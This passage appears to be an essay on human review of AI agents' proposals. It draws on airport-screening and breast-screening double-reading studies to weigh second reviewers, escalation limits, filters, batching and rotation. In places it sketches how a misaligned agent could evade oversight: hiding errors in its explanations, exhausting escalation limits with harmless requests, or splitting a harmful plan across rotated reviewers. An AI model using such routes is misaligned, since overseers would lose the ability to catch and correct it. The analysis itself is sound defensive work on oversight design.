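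Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the projected images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A reviewer could then catch most of the planted errors and still miss real ones. Others might start to expect traps and reject more good proposals. That didn't happen in the test with letters, but whether a display contains a T has a definite answer, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a plan is bad.

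### A second reviewer

Suppose 20 of an AI's 1,000 proposals are wrong, and a reviewer catches 13.6% of them, the rate among Anthropic's testers. About 17 get through. A second reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would catch 13.6% of those 17, leaving about 15. Adding the second reviewer would double the work and stop only two or three more errors. Catching more than half of the errors would take five such reviewers in total.

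In practice, two people who read the same proposal will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI's explanation hides the error so well in 16 of the 20 wrong proposals that anyone who reads it has a 2% chance of noticing. The other four errors are easier, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching them. Each reviewer still catches 13.6% overall, but the second one now adds only about half as much:

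| Reviewers | Wrong proposals caught | Wrong proposals let through |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 5.1 | 14.9 |
| Two, misled by the same explanations | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Two, where the second always copies the first | 2.7 | 17.3 |

Breast screening provides evidence on real second reviewers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on a Dutch region where the second reader of each mammogram couldn't see the first reader's decision. For every 10,000 screens, adding the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 62 to 70 and the number of women called back for tests from about 300 to about 360.

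*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women in England to test whether hiding the first reader's decision affects the second reader's. When the first reader wanted to call back a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the first decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw no problem, the second reader wanted to call the woman back about 2.3% of the time either way.

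So second readers seem to have followed colleagues' decisions to call women back more than their decisions not to. That is a reason to doubt that hiding the first decision would improve AI review much, since the worst case there is a first reviewer who approves something harmful. But nearly all the women were healthy, so the 2.3% figure could mask a difference among the few who had cancer. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which screening found 83% of cancers when the first decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible, although more women without cancer had biopsies. In England, hiding the first decision made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. The English comparison is also imperfect, because first readers called back fewer women when second readers couldn't see their decisions, which the hiding can't have caused.

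The influence of a first opinion probably depends on who gives it. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 Scottish cases in which second readers could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. The researchers found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but they couldn't rule one out.

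In these programmes, the second reader always had the mammogram itself. Hiding the first reviewer's decision is less useful if both reviewers depend on the same AI's account of the case. A second reviewer of a coding agent's work could instead see the user's request and the changed files, without the agent's explanation. That would make the two reviews more independent, but this is untested.

A second reviewer also adds mistaken rejections. If each reviewer rejects 2% of the 980 correct proposals and either can block a proposal, the number of correct proposals blocked rises from about 20 to 39. English screening centres deal with this by sending disagreements to a third reader or a group.

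### Sending people fewer decisions

If reviewers get tired, one remedy is to ask them for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's argument to the US government that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* supports the idea with a model in which safety is highest when people review only some of the risky actions. The model assumes that each request tires the reviewer and doesn't measure how real people respond.

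The fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind is better evidence. People reviewed only the sentences on which the AI was unsure, and together they and the AI were more accurate than the AI alone. A filter that selects likely errors also makes errors more common among the cases people see. This should help if reviewers, like airport screeners, miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

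However, fewer requests don't guarantee more careful answers. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote standing rules for an agent saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked less of its overreach. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group, participants had personally approved 133. They also didn't clearly save time once Yan included the time spent writing the rules. The groups differed in more than the number of requests, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking less often.

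Some systems could use people's past approvals to decide what to stop asking about. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or time pressure rather than a real preference. If so, the system would stop asking about actions that people had approved only because they were tired, rushed or used to approving.

A limit on escalations also needs a rule for what happens once the agent reaches it. If further actions go ahead automatically, a misaligned agent could use up the limit with harmless requests first. If they stop, the agent may be unable to finish its work. Anthropic's automated check returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user may be more alert after these blocks, but could also be easier for a persistent agent to get past than the automated check.

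The proposer shouldn't control the filter, because the proposer could leave out the cases that matter most. An organisation can better estimate what the filter misses if it also reviews a random sample of the remaining cases.

### Grouped decisions, rotation and breaks

Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together. This could reveal patterns that a user would miss when reviewing one step at a time, such as ten small payments to the same account that each fall below the limit for extra checks. But grouping can also make it easier to approve or reject everything without reading it, as Cigna's doctors appear to have done when they signed off denials in batches. Grouping may work better when the cases are related and the reviewer can still reject one of them separately.

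They also recommend enforced breaks, shorter shifts and moving people between tasks. The best support for this from AI review is that Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but that study didn't test whether a break would bring the catch rate back up.

Unlike breaks, rotation brings in a new reviewer, who may not know what the agent did earlier or what normal work looks like. Rotation could also help an agent get a harmful plan approved in pieces, because each reviewer would see only one step. An organisation that rotates its reviewers would therefore still need one person to review the whole plan.
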